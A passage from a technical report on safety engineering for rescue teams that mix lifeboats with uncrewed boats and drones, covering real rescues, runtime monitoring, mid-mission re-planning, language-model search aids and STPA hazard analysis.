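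The engineers also used a second carrier boat, the ROAZ II, in the final demonstration. Its top speed was only 10 knots, and Matos and colleagues acknowledge that it did not meet the project's requirements for speed and range. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, ICARUS aimed to build a proof of concept for rescue experts to evaluate. Its trials are therefore better evidence that the parts could work together than that cold, frightened people could board the raft in a rough sea.

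The capsule also shows a weakness in the 30-metre rule. Software that applied the rule only to boats with propellers might let any boat with a water jet approach at full speed. The rule would be safer if it set a maximum weight and speed for each distance, so that the capsule could approach slowly while the larger boat stayed back.

### The rescue off Oman

In June 2026, an uncrewed boat picked up the two crew members of a US Army Apache helicopter from the sea, in what US officials described as the first rescue of its kind. The helicopter had come down off Oman at around 3 a.m. local time on 9 June. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) quotes a military spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, who said that the boat, the Navy's Corsair, was chosen for its "proximity and capability".

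The Corsair's maker says the boat is 24 feet (7.3 metres) long and can carry 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms), so two adults were well within its limit. It was already in the region because the naval unit Task Force 59 had begun using the boats there in late March. The unit uses uncrewed vehicles mainly to watch the sea, and the analyst Bryan Clark told AFP that such boats "aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue".

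The boat located the two aviators, and they boarded it, according to ABC7's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026). It took them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. The military said the whole rescue took about two hours and that both were in stable condition. It did not say how much of that time passed before the boat reached them.

AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that an operator piloted the boat from afar. As far as the public accounts show, the final approach was therefore remotely controlled, even though the maker calls the Corsair an autonomous vessel. The accounts leave out what the operator could see in the dark, how the boat found the aviators, and whether it stopped its engine while they climbed aboard.

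It is also unclear how the helicopter picked up the two people. AFP describes it plucking them out of the sea, while the official account could mean that it lifted them straight from the deck. In a deck lift, they would have been under the rotor wash on a small uncrewed boat that the operator had to keep steady. To be picked up from the water, they would have had to leave the boat they had just reached. A service planning a similar transfer would have to choose one method and practise it with the helicopter's crew.

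The rescue shows that a nearby uncrewed boat controlled by a person can get two people out of the sea at night if they are able to board. This goes further than the relay described earlier, in which the boat only stays with a casualty until a crew arrives. But it is a single success, and the military had good reason to publicise it. The two survivors were probably also easier to help than many casualties, since military aircrew normally have survival equipment and training. The Gulf region's warm June seas probably helped too. After two hours in cold water, the same people might have been unable to climb aboard.

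For the capsize, the case supports allowing the surface vehicle to attempt a pickup when the lifeboat can't arrive in time, the casualty is responding and able to climb, and the operator has a live view of the water around the hull. The mission definition would also have to let the on-scene coordinator waive the 30-metre limit. If the casualty stops responding during the approach, the operator should stop the propeller and call the lifeboat.

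## Changing the plan during a mission

The U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's *Aviation Risk Management GAR 2.0* warns aircrews that their plans "often have a shelf-life" and may be out of date soon after launch. In the capsize, the wind might rise, a battery might drain faster than expected, or a relative might phone to report a different number of people aboard. A person or a system has to detect the change, and the team then has to replace part of its plan while the vehicles are still moving.

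### Failures that software can watch for

The simplest runtime monitors compare a reading with a limit, such as a quadcopter's battery level with its reserve. Monitors are more useful when they give a warning before the vehicle does something dangerous. Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors that warned of risky mode changes in advance, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof that the monitors' code was correct, along with tests for crashes and for excessive use of time and memory. Such a proof can't show that the engineers chose the right conditions to monitor.

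A vehicle can also stay safe but fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts a command's effects and rejects it if the vehicle could no longer finish its mission, for instance because too little fuel would remain. In simulated road driving with deliberately faulty commands, conventional safety monitors missed these faults, and the new monitor improved mission success. The uncrewed boat in the capsize needs a similar monitor that keeps recalculating how much energy the trip home would take, because an alarm at 20 per cent battery may come too late if the wind has risen.

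Monitors often refer problems to a person. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that, among 34 developers surveyed, the most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator (30 per cent), followed by handing over control (20 per cent). *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes road vehicles that alert a remote control centre when they can't resolve a problem, and an operator there takes over.

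Taking over from an automated vehicle takes time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Surveys about merchant ships suggest that people may need minutes. The vehicle therefore needs something safe to do in the meantime.

### Events nobody wrote a condition for

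A diver's flag means people may be underwater, but collision-avoidance software may treat it as a small floating object. Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout to handle such cases. It gives a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret pictures) a camera image with several numbered routes drawn over open water. The model picks one of these short routes, which the boat follows slowly, or has the boat hold position. An operator can take over with a joystick at any moment. The system never edits the voyage plan, because the researchers followed a draft IMO code that required a person to approve such changes.

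At least 11 people judged which routes were acceptable in each of 40 harbour scenes. The best model chose an acceptable route in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for always holding position and 50 per cent for always taking the route furthest to starboard. With so few scenes, the margins of error overlap. The models usually recognised fires but did worst with divers' flags and people overboard, which is a serious weakness for a rescue boat. Newer models may do better with small, distant objects.

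The researchers also made five runs on the water with real operators. Every step from alert to takeover worked, though the model took about 30 seconds to respond. The runs showed that the boat could carry out a cautious manoeuvre after an alert, but they didn't test whether it would have detected the flag, because somebody raised each alert by hand.

A rescue team therefore still depends on people to report what its monitors don't cover. ICAO's *What is required of an On-Scene Coordinator (OSC)* says the on-scene coordinator should regularly update the mission coordinator on the weather, the sea conditions, the results so far and any changes made or suggested to the plan. In New Zealand, NZSAR tells the person in charge to hold planning meetings at least every two hours. The fixed-wing drone in the capsize could complete its flight between two such meetings, so certain reports, such as a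 new casualty or a lost vehicle, should trigger a review at once, whoever makes them.

### From a warning to a new plan

Engineers often describe self-adapting machines as running a loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge (MAPE-K). In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues added people to each stage and gave examples from their rescue-drone system. People may change the mission's goals or plans, or temporarily take manual control.

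The danger is that people and software may follow competing plans. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, in which software that had misjudged the aircraft's angle kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A rescue team can reduce this risk by following a fixed sequence:

1. **Make the vehicles safe.** Stop or redirect any vehicle that the change puts at risk or makes dangerous to others. The rest carry on, and a drone watching a casualty keeps watching.
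2. **Establish what changed.** Find out who reported it, when, and whether they saw it or inferred it.
3. **Decide whether the goal or only the method must change.** Stronger wind usually changes how the team searches, while another missing person changes what it is trying to achieve.
4. **Re-plan the affected tasks.** Leave the others alone, because every new order is another chance for a mistake.
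5. **Get approval.** The on-scene coordinator can change the plan as conditions require, but has to keep the mission coordinator informed and should discuss changes beforehand when practicable. ICAO gives the on-scene coordinator more freedom to act when communication with the rescue centre is poor. A change to the goal should go to the mission coordinator whenever the link allows.
6. **Tell everyone.** Cancel the old orders explicitly, get each operator and crew to confirm the new ones, and update every vehicle's lost-link behaviour.

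In an emergency, the first step must be taken without waiting for the others. For example, a quadcopter about to exceed its wind limit should land even if no one has agreed on a new search area yet.

### A third casualty

Suppose that 75 minutes into the search for the capsized boat, a quadcopter is watching one of the two missing people, who is clinging to a cool box. The surface vehicle is waiting 50 metres away, and the lifeboat will arrive in 12 minutes. A relative then phones the rescue centre to say that a teenager was also aboard, without a lifejacket. The wind has risen to 9 metres per second and will probably exceed the quadcopters' limit of 10 metres per second within ten minutes. The figures in this example are invented.

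The mission coordinator needs to know whether the relative saw the teenager board or only heard about the trip. The surface vehicle's operator can also ask the casualty through the loudspeaker to raise an arm if three people were aboard. The casualty raises an arm, then points towards the headland.

The surface vehicle has 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy left and is 6 km from its harbour, directly upwind. It has to keep 1 kWh in reserve. Before the wind rose, each kilometre would have taken 0.4 kWh, so the boat could have spared 1.6 kWh. At 0.6 kWh per kilometre, it can spare only 0.4 kWh:

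5 − (6 × 0.6) − 1 = 0.4 kWh

Holding position uses 1 kilowatt, so the boat can now wait for 24 minutes instead of 96. The existing rules and search plan settle most of what happens next:

| Question | Rule or earlier decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many people is the team looking for? | Only a person may change the number | The mission coordinator changes it from two to three |
| Can the quadcopters keep flying? | They must land before the wind exceeds 10 metres per second | Both go back, once the surface vehicle's camera is on the casualty |
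| Who watches the casualty? | Someone must keep him in view until pickup | The surface vehicle stays for 12 minutes |
| Where should the fixed-wing drone search? | After 73 minutes, zones A and B were about equally worth searching | It goes to zone B, because the teenager may be there |
| Can the surface vehicle join it after the pickup? | The boat must have enough energy to get home | No, unless somebody waives the rule |

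When the lifeboat arrives, the surface vehicle will have 4.8 kWh left. The search area beyond the headland is 2 km further downwind, so getting there would take 0.8 kWh. Searching for half an hour at 2 kW would take another 1 kWh, and the 8 km trip home 4.8 kWh. With the reserve, the total is 7.6 kWh, which is 2.8 kWh more than the surface vehicle will have.

If the surface vehicle doesn't have to return, it can search for an hour and a half and still have 1 kWh for its lights, radio and a final move away from the rocks. The mission coordinator must then decide whether to accept its probable loss. That decision depends largely on the casualty's condition, which the skipper will learn only after the pickup. If the casualty is stable, the lifeboat can carry on to the headland with him aboard, and the surface vehicle adds little. If he needs to get to hospital immediately, the surface vehicle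 may be the only vessel available to look for the teenager.

### Revising search priorities from clues

The casualty's gesture towards the headland is useful, but a conventional planning program can't use it until somebody turns it into probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, had language models do this in a simulated search for five hikers, in three groups, missing in a 7 by 7 km wilderness. The models were given a terrain map and a written account of the hikers, including their ages, fitness, planned destination and last sighting. They were also given notes on how fast different people walk and their tendency to head for water.

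In each cycle, the model inferred where each group might have gone and ranked the most promising squares on the map. A separate program then assigned ten drones to the best squares they could all reach, provided each drone had enough energy to get there, search, return and keep a reserve. The drones' findings went into the next cycle.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with six methods that didn't use a language model. Three of them had no clues to work with and found nobody: back-and-forth lines, a search of the nearest unsearched squares, and a probability map that started out uniform. The other three started with a map based on the clues and found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the five hikers. The best language model found all five in every run, but results varied greatly between models:

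| Language model | Runs that found all five | Average found | Computation per cycle | Average search time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 22 s | 18 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 5 | 4.8 | 54 s | 13 min |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 142 s | 22 min |
| Qwen Plus | 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 239 s | 47 min |
| Qwen Flash | 0 of 5 | 1.6 | 19 s | – |

The search times leave out a fixed one-hour delay before the drones launched. Qwen3 Max needed the fewest cycles, 3.2 on average, but finished about four minutes later than DeepSeek V4 Pro because it took longer to compute each one. With Qwen Plus, computation took roughly 22 of the 47 minutes. A new cycle started only when all ten drones were idle, so they waited during that time. A rescue service could avoid some of this waiting by keeping the drones on their old tasks until the new priorities arrive.

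Delay also makes the answer less accurate if people are moving. A one-knot current carries a swimmer about 120 metres in 239 seconds, nearly half the width of a square in the simulation, but only 11 metres in 22 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' workflow doesn't include human approval of the new priorities, and adding it would make each cycle longer.

The model worked much better when it advised the assignment program than when it assigned the drones directly. With direct assignment, only two of five runs found everybody. Even in the full system, 26 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses gave priority to squares that nobody could enter, but the assignment program filtered these out. Removing the step in which the model reasoned about the hikers' movements cut the average number found from 5.0 to 3.2.

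All five runs used the same map and story, though the hikers' wandering varied. Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested the system with real drones, wind or communication delays. The story also suited the method, since the family with a child went to a pond, which matched the notes' claim that people seek water. People adrift at sea have much less choice about where they go. In the capsize, a model might usefully suggest that the teenager tried to swim ashore, but the drift calculation should still determine how far they could have got.

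### The survey vessel that stayed out

Better monitoring doesn't help if people ignore the warnings. CHIRP, a confidential incident reporting programme, describes such a case in *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*. The vessel's marine team was concerned about worsening weather, but the mission was extended beyond the vessel's planned limits under commercial pressure. The vessel capsized in a busy stretch of water on its way back to port and was eventually recovered.

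The operations team understood the danger, but the commercial team did not. CHIRP calls for clarity about who has final authority over launching and recovering such vessels, and asks whether the decision-makers accepted more risk because nobody was on board. The account shows that a written limit offers little protection if people who don't understand the risk can overrule those who do, but it doesn't give the vessel's size, the wind speed or the length of the extension.

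A capsized uncrewed boat is an obstacle to passing vessels, and its moving parts or live electrical systems may injure anyone who approaches it. CHIRP also notes an IMO decision that state-funded rescue services don't have to recover uncrewed vessels, so the owner may need another way to recover the boat.

### When a limit should give way

This case supports firm limits, because people may talk themselves into one more hour when stopping is expensive. But a limit that someone set in an office can also stop a rescue that would have worked. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Air Operations Manual* (2021) deals with this by allowing pilots to depart from policy when they judge it necessary for flight safety or to save a life. It was written mainly for crewed aircraft, but its rules on acceptable risk are a useful model for uncrewed vehicles:

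| Purpose of the mission | Acceptable risk to the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Likely to save a life | Damage that may make it unrecoverable, if there is no suitable alternative and a reasonable chance of success |
| Likely to relieve intense pain or suffering, or may save a life | Damage, if the crew can reasonably expect to recover it |
| Likely to save property | Damage that costs unquestionably less than the property is worth, if they fully expect to recover it |

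Probable loss of the aircrew is not acceptable for any of these purposes. The survey vessel's extension would clearly have failed this test because its purpose was commercial.

A rescue is harder to judge, since taking almost any risk might save somebody. The conditions about alternatives and the chance of success are important here because they require the coordinator to explain why this vehicle is needed and what it can achieve, not just say that a life is at stake.

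The manual also makes it easier to delay a mission than to start one, because either the commanding officer or the pilot may delay it if they think conditions are unsafe. With a similar rule, the survey vessel's marine team could have refused the extension even if the commercial team wanted it. In a mixed rescue team, the operator should be able to stop a vehicle at any time, but only a named person should be able to waive a limit, and only for a stated reason and period.

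In the capsize, the mission coordinator should be free to waive the rule that the surface vehicle must be able to return home, because that rule mainly protects the vehicle. The quadcopters' wind limit should still apply while there are people beneath them. If the lifeboat has to leave with the casualty and the teenager may still be alive, an hour and a half of searching is probably worth losing the surface vehicle. The coordinator should then tell nearby vessels where the vehicle is likely to drift and arrange for someone to collect it.

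## Analysing hazards before deployment

Hazard analysis is an organised search for dangers before a team goes to sea. It is needed because limits on wind, battery or distance protect people only from dangers that somebody foresaw. A manufacturer can analyse its own boat or drone, but a rescue service also has to know what could happen when the vehicles, their operators and a lifeboat crew work together.

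### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once halted ferries in Washington State. To prevent theft, a rental company had installed a device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars ashore until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices and the ferries had all worked as designed.

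The team at the capsized boat could have an accident of the same kind, with no fault in any vehicle. Suppose a quadcopter watching a casualty reaches its battery reserve and flies home, as its rules require. The surface vehicle, also following its rules, stays outside the 30-metre limit with its camera aimed at the position the quadcopter last reported. The lifeboat reaches that position six minutes later, by which time a one-knot current has carried the casualty about 185 metres away.

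Engineers have traditionally looked for parts that fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the parts, the ways each can fail and the consequences. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". Suppose the team loses sight of a casualty only if the drone's camera and the boat's camera both fail, and each fails on one mission in 100. The tree then gives a probability of:

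0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one mission in 10,000, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Fog would obscure the view of both cameras at once, even if both were working. Calculated failure rates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

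These methods still suit a motor or a pump. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which no part fails, because its users start from commands instead of parts. They work out which commands could be unsafe, in what circumstances, and why a person or a program might give them anyway.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods had found, plus many more, and cost much less. They wrote the method's handbook, so tests by other people are more persuasive. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial in which specialists from NASA, ICAO and the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities applied STPA to real systems that had already been through a standard safety assessment. They found real flaws that independent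 teams had overlooked. In surveys, the participants also judged STPA superior, but that is weaker evidence than the flaws, especially as Thomas was both the handbook's co-author and the evaluation's first author.

### STPA on the capsize mission

The analysis begins with the losses that the team can't accept. For the capsize, these could be a death or injury and the loss of a vehicle. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Two are enough for a small example:

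- H1: A boat with a turning propeller is within 30 metres of a person in the water.
- H2: Nobody is watching a casualty whom the team has already found.

The second hazard is on the list because doing nothing can kill people in a rescue. A rescue boat that stops may leave somebody to drift away, so stopping is not as safe as it usually is for a factory robot.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back:

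```
Mission coordinator
   ↓ search areas, priorities      ↑ finds, requests for help
On-scene coordinator (lifeboat skipper)
   ↓ requests for the vehicle      ↑ acceptance or refusal
Operator ashore
   ↓ approval or rejection         ↑ proposed route, pictures
Planning software
   ↓ route and speed               ↑ position, battery, detections
Surface vehicle
   ↓ movement                      ↑ what its sensors pick up
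Casualty and surrounding water
```

Each controller, human or software, acts on a model of the situation, which an operator holds mostly in their head and software stores as data. Many unsafe commands would be reasonable if the controller's model still matched what is happening on the water.

The analysts then examine each command in turn. In this example, the command is "send the surface vehicle to the casualty", and the operator gives it by approving a route. A command can be unsafe if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or continues too long. For each case, the analysts look for a cause and write a constraint to prevent it. Thomas (2020) provides sentence patterns for these constraints, such as "shall not provide" a command under a certain condition, or "shall provide" it within so many seconds of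 an event. All the figures in the table were invented for this report, except the 30-metre limit.

| Form | What happens | Possible cause | Testable constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The quadcopter leaves and nobody sends the surface vehicle (H2) | The operator's screen still shows the quadcopter's last picture | The software shall alert the operator and propose a replacement within 5 seconds of a drone leaving a casualty |
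| Given wrongly | The route runs past a second swimmer (H1) | The second swimmer is still an unreviewed alert, and the software steers only around confirmed people | The software shall not propose a route within 30 metres of a possible person whom the operator has not ruled out |
| Badly timed | The operator approves a route based on an old position (H1) | A question about another vehicle came first | The vehicle shall not act on an approval that comes more than 30 seconds after the position fix |
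| Stopped too soon | The vehicle turns for home before the lifeboat arrives (H2) | The wind has risen, so the trip home needs more energy | The vehicle shall warn the operator at least 15 minutes before it has to leave |
| Continued too long | The vehicle keeps coming while the casualty swims towards it (H1) | It measures the distance to its stopping point, not to the person | The vehicle shall stop its propeller within 2 seconds of detecting anyone 40 metres away or closer |

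A tester can check each constraint with a stopwatch or a tape measure, but could not measure compliance with "the operator shall take care near swimmers". The numbers must also be consistent with each other. At 3 metres per second, the vehicle in the last row covers 6 metres in two seconds. If the casualty swims 2 metres towards it in that time, they are 32 metres apart when the propeller stops, just outside the limit.

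### Approving a plan that has gone out of date

The third row describes an accident in which everyone does their job. Suppose the software plans for the vehicle to stop 50 metres down-current of the casualty. The plan allows for drift during the trip but assumes that the vehicle leaves at once. If the operator takes 90 seconds to approve the route, the casualty drifts 46 metres further than the plan allowed, and the vehicle would stop 4 metres from them.

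The longest safe delay depends on the planned distance d, the 30-metre limit and the drift speed v:

t = (d − 30) / v

With a planned distance of 50 metres and a one-knot current, the delay can be no longer than 39 seconds, so the 30-second constraint leaves a small margin for errors in position. In a two-knot current, the maximum delay is 19 seconds, so a fixed 30-second limit would be unsafe.

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a general model of one operator who approves or rejects plans for several drones. It identifies 130 scenarios that could lead to an unsafe command. In one, a request becomes urgent while it waits for the operator, but nothing on the screen changes. In another, the operator approves a sound plan, but circumstances change before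 the drones carry it out.

In a third scenario, a safety measure itself causes a problem. If the software updates a plan too often, the operator can never finish checking one version before the next arrives. The 30-second expiry could do this to an operator who needs 35 seconds to review a route. The operator could instead approve an instruction, such as "stop 50 metres down-current of this casualty", and leave the software to update the coordinates. The software should request approval again if the new route differs greatly from the one the operator saw.

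Johnson and colleagues derived 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for designers, including which controller must check that an approved command is still appropriate. For the surface vehicle, the software can check distance and drift, while the operator is better placed to judge whether the casualty still needs it. They analysed an abstract system, so their results don't show how often any of the 130 scenarios would occur.

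### Checking that the rules fit together

Constraints can also contradict one another. If the quadcopter leaves, the first row of the table requires the software to propose a replacement, but the second row forbids this if the only route runs past an unreviewed alert. A careful reader can spot one such conflict among five rules, but probably not among several hundred.

*An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) combines STPA with mathematical proof. In its case study of a seabed survey, a surface vehicle holds its position in a shipping channel and then recovers small underwater vehicles, while keeping a link to a drone. The planning software is almost certainly the system that had such trouble in Plymouth Sound, since the same partners and some of the same engineers worked on both.

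None of the vehicles could avoid collisions by itself, so the plans had to keep them apart. The researchers applied STPA to the command "generate plan" and found that the software might send a vehicle through a no-go zone, produce no plan, or start planning while the operator was still setting the goals. They derived a requirement from each possibility. For example, planning can start only after the operator has confirmed all the goals.

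They then wrote requirements in Event-B, a mathematical language for describing how a system changes. An Event-B model contains events, such as starting a mission, and invariants, which are statements that must remain true after every event. Proof software checks whether any event could break an invariant. If two invariants conflict, the proof fails and the engineers know they have to change something.

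One invariant is especially relevant to rescue. It required that, throughout a mission:

capabilities needed ⊆ capabilities of the assigned vehicles

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. No one can guarantee this if vehicles may leave partway through, so the researchers suggested checking it only at the start. In the capsize, rising wind grounds both quadcopters after 75 minutes. A check at launch would not show whether the remaining vehicles could still do the job, so a rescue team should repeat the check whenever a vehicle drops out.

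Dghaym and colleagues also designed a separate program that checks every plan against every no-go zone before any vehicle receives the plan. Engineers can replace the planning software without proving the checker correct again, which would help a service that wanted to try a newer planner. The checker dealt only with no-go zones, and the researchers left more changeable conditions at sea for later work. A no-go zone around a drifting swimmer, for example, would have to move with the swimmer.

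The researchers also translated their model into working code by hand, so a mistake in the translation could make the code break a rule they had proved. A proof can't show that a rule is wise, either. For example, if communication failed during a recovery, their suggested responses would keep the surface vehicle in position while the underwater vehicle came up, perhaps beside a turning propeller.

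### Unsafe combinations

In the capsize, either the quadcopter or the surface vehicle can safely leave the casualty if the other stays, but it is dangerous for both to leave. An analyst who considers one command at a time could miss this danger.

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) outlines an extension that examines commands together. Two controllers with two possible commands each can give or withhold them in 2⁴, or 16, combinations, ignoring order. Five vehicles with two commands each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so an algorithm does part of the sorting. Analysts look for causes in nine features of teamwork, including shared authority, handovers, and changes in the team's members or connections.

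The full method is called STPA-Teaming. Kopeikin applied it to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Analysts using the method look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the capsize, there would be a gap if two operators each thought the other was watching the casualty, and an overlap if two people were steering the same boat.

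This is encouraging, but the method's designer carried out the second analysis, and a second analysis with a longer list of things to look for will usually find something new. A fairer comparison would give two independent teams the same system and the same number of days. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applied the method to a different problem, aircraft that have to keep a laser link pointed at each other. It too identified flaws in coordination as well as failures of single components.

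There is some evidence from real flights that such problems occur. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to study a five-day military course in Norway. One trainee assigned tasks to up to three drones while another handled launches, landings and batteries, and trainees alternated between the two jobs.

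After swapping jobs, trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Frequent "new detection" alerts made them miss other cues, and they were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise or whether a task would continue. The drones' automatic responses to lost links and low batteries worked reliably. The course was military and the detailed analysis covers one session, but a rescue service could easily have the same trouble when a busy skipper hands control of the airspace to someone else. A fixed phrase such as "I have the air" would make the change of authority explicit.

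### Hazard trees for human interaction

*Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues, 2021), part of the Notre Dame research, provides ready-made hazard trees for small drones, which could help lifeboat stations that have no safety engineer. Each tree starts from a hazard and helps users find where people interact with the drone, at which stages of the mission they do so, and what could make the interaction go wrong. For a float drop, a team might follow a branch about approvals and realise that the operator could be looking at a picture from the wrong quadcopter.

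The researchers compared the trees with recent drone incidents reported by the media and regulators, and found that the trees covered a wide variety of uses. Six experts then used them to identify hazards in drone missions, and the trees helped stimulate their thinking about safety. This shows that specialists can work with the trees, but not how many hazards a volunteer crew would still overlook. Reported incidents may also leave out mistakes that a pilot corrected in time. Fuzz testing, in which software tries unusual human inputs, could identify some of these mistakes, and *HIFuzz* (2023) produces reports for this kind of later safety analysis.

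### What nobody drew

The control structure diagram for the capsize has no line from the lifeboat to the surface vehicle, although the lifeboat's crew may have a handheld controller for taking over the vehicle when the shore link fails. As a result, none of the table's five rows covers a skipper and an operator commanding the vehicle at the same time, and nothing in the table would show a reader that this case is missing.

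This is the most serious weakness of STPA, because every later step depends on the drawing. In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem by building an autonomous ship's control structure from current shipping operations and seafarers' experience. A rescue service could do the same by walking a lifeboat crew through a mission and noting every switch, radio call and hand signal. The drawing should also include helicopters, as the Penn State plays did.

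Different analysts can also reach different results from the same drawing. *Towards Hazard Analysis Result Verification for Autonomous Ships* (2025) notes that such analyses are often partly subjective, and proposes checking them with timed automata (mathematical models with clocks). These checks could reveal a deadline a boat can't meet, but they would miss a controller left out of the model.

### Teams that change during the mission

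The original drawing, even if complete at launch, will be wrong by the end of the search if the team has changed. It may have lost both quadcopters and gained a fishing boat. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, encountered this problem at a quarry where driverless vehicles carry stone. A central system controls the fleet, but a person can take over one vehicle by remote control, for instance to remove it for repair.

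Using STPA, Baumgart and Punnekkat identified 15 unsafe control actions for this takeover alone. For example, the central system might release a vehicle by mistake, leaving it moving with nobody in control. But they consider the method best suited to single, unchanging systems. It can miss cases in which two machines have conflicting records of who is in charge, or in which each waits for the other to act.

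They propose adding a model of the machines' states, such as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Software can trace the possible sequences of moves. In the capsize, control of the surface vehicle could be a single token that is with the shore, with the lifeboat, or in transit between them. If a lost message can leave the token in transit permanently, this analysis reveals the fault before deployment.

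Other researchers plan for change in advance. Diemert and Weber (2023) extended STPA to systems that alter their own behaviour while running, and *A systems approach to hazard identification* (2024) covers changes in an uncrewed boat's level of autonomy. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) starts from a family of drone configurations instead of one fixed system. Engineers write the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with blanks for the features that vary, and generate a version for each combination. The five uncrewed vehicles in the capsize could form 31 teams, counting those with only one vehicle. A service could start with the most likely teams, such as the one without quadcopters.

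A composite analysis combines existing hazard studies of each machine. *SafeSoCPS* (2022) tested this on paper with a land rescue team made up of a control station and three robots, which search for victims, clear obstacles and carry people to safety. Software compares the wording of the faults in each study and links those that seem related. In the resulting graph, wrong coordinates from the control station lead to wrong navigation by each robot in turn, and then to a failed mission.

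The software measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides what two descriptions share by everything that appears in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the similarity score is based on shared words, "casualty lost" and "casualty lost from view" score 0.5 because they share two of their four distinct words. "Casualty lost" and "swimmer out of sight" score zero, although they may describe the same event. A rescue service that wanted to combine its suppliers' analyses would first have to get the suppliers to use the same terms.

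Separate analyses of the four systems found 73 general faults and 30 interaction faults, while the composite analysis found 86 and 49. The gain in interaction faults is large, but *SafeSoCPS* reports that little thought was given to collaboration in the separate analyses, so some increase was almost inevitable. The method in *SafeSoCPS* builds on fault trees and other traditional studies. It can trace a fault from one vehicle to the next, but it may not reveal an accident that involves no fault, like the one at the ferries. For a mixed rescue team, it would therefore complement STPA rather than replace it.

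### Deciding which hazards to fix first

STPA produces a list of dangers without their probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random in the way that probability calculations assume. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but a service with 130 scenarios and a small budget still has to decide which to address first.

Several groups working on autonomous ships have tried to supply the missing numbers. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026) expanded earlier work that ran STPA and fault trees in parallel. *Advancing safety in autonomous shipping through modern hazard analysis methods* and *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* feed STPA results into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events whose probabilities depend on one another.

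The dependence can make a great difference. Suppose the surface vehicle's operator is overloaded 20 per cent of the time. An overloaded operator approves 20 per cent of routes too late and misses half of the warnings that the vehicle is too close to someone. At other times, the figures are 1 per cent and 5 per cent. Overall, 4.8 per cent of approvals are late and the operator misses 14 per cent of warnings. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 0.7 per cent chance of both. But overload makes both more likely at once, so the correct figure is:

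(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0204

That is about 2 per cent, three times as high. Every number in this example is made up, and real ones are hard to get. Simulator records could supply some of them, such as how long operators take to approve a route when several requests arrive together. Until a service has such records, it can rank hazards by how much harm they would do, whether the team could recover in time and how easy they are to prevent. A late approval near a swimmer would rank near the top, because the harm could be fatal and an expiry time on approvals is easy to add.

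## Testing the team and learning from failures

A hazard analysis produces rules, such as stopping the propeller within 2 seconds of detecting someone nearby. Tests show whether the vehicles and people follow those rules, and can reveal dangers the analysis missed. The cheapest and safest tests should come first, so that a failure such as a boat not stopping can be found in a simulator, where it can't hurt anyone.

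### From simulation to a full exercise

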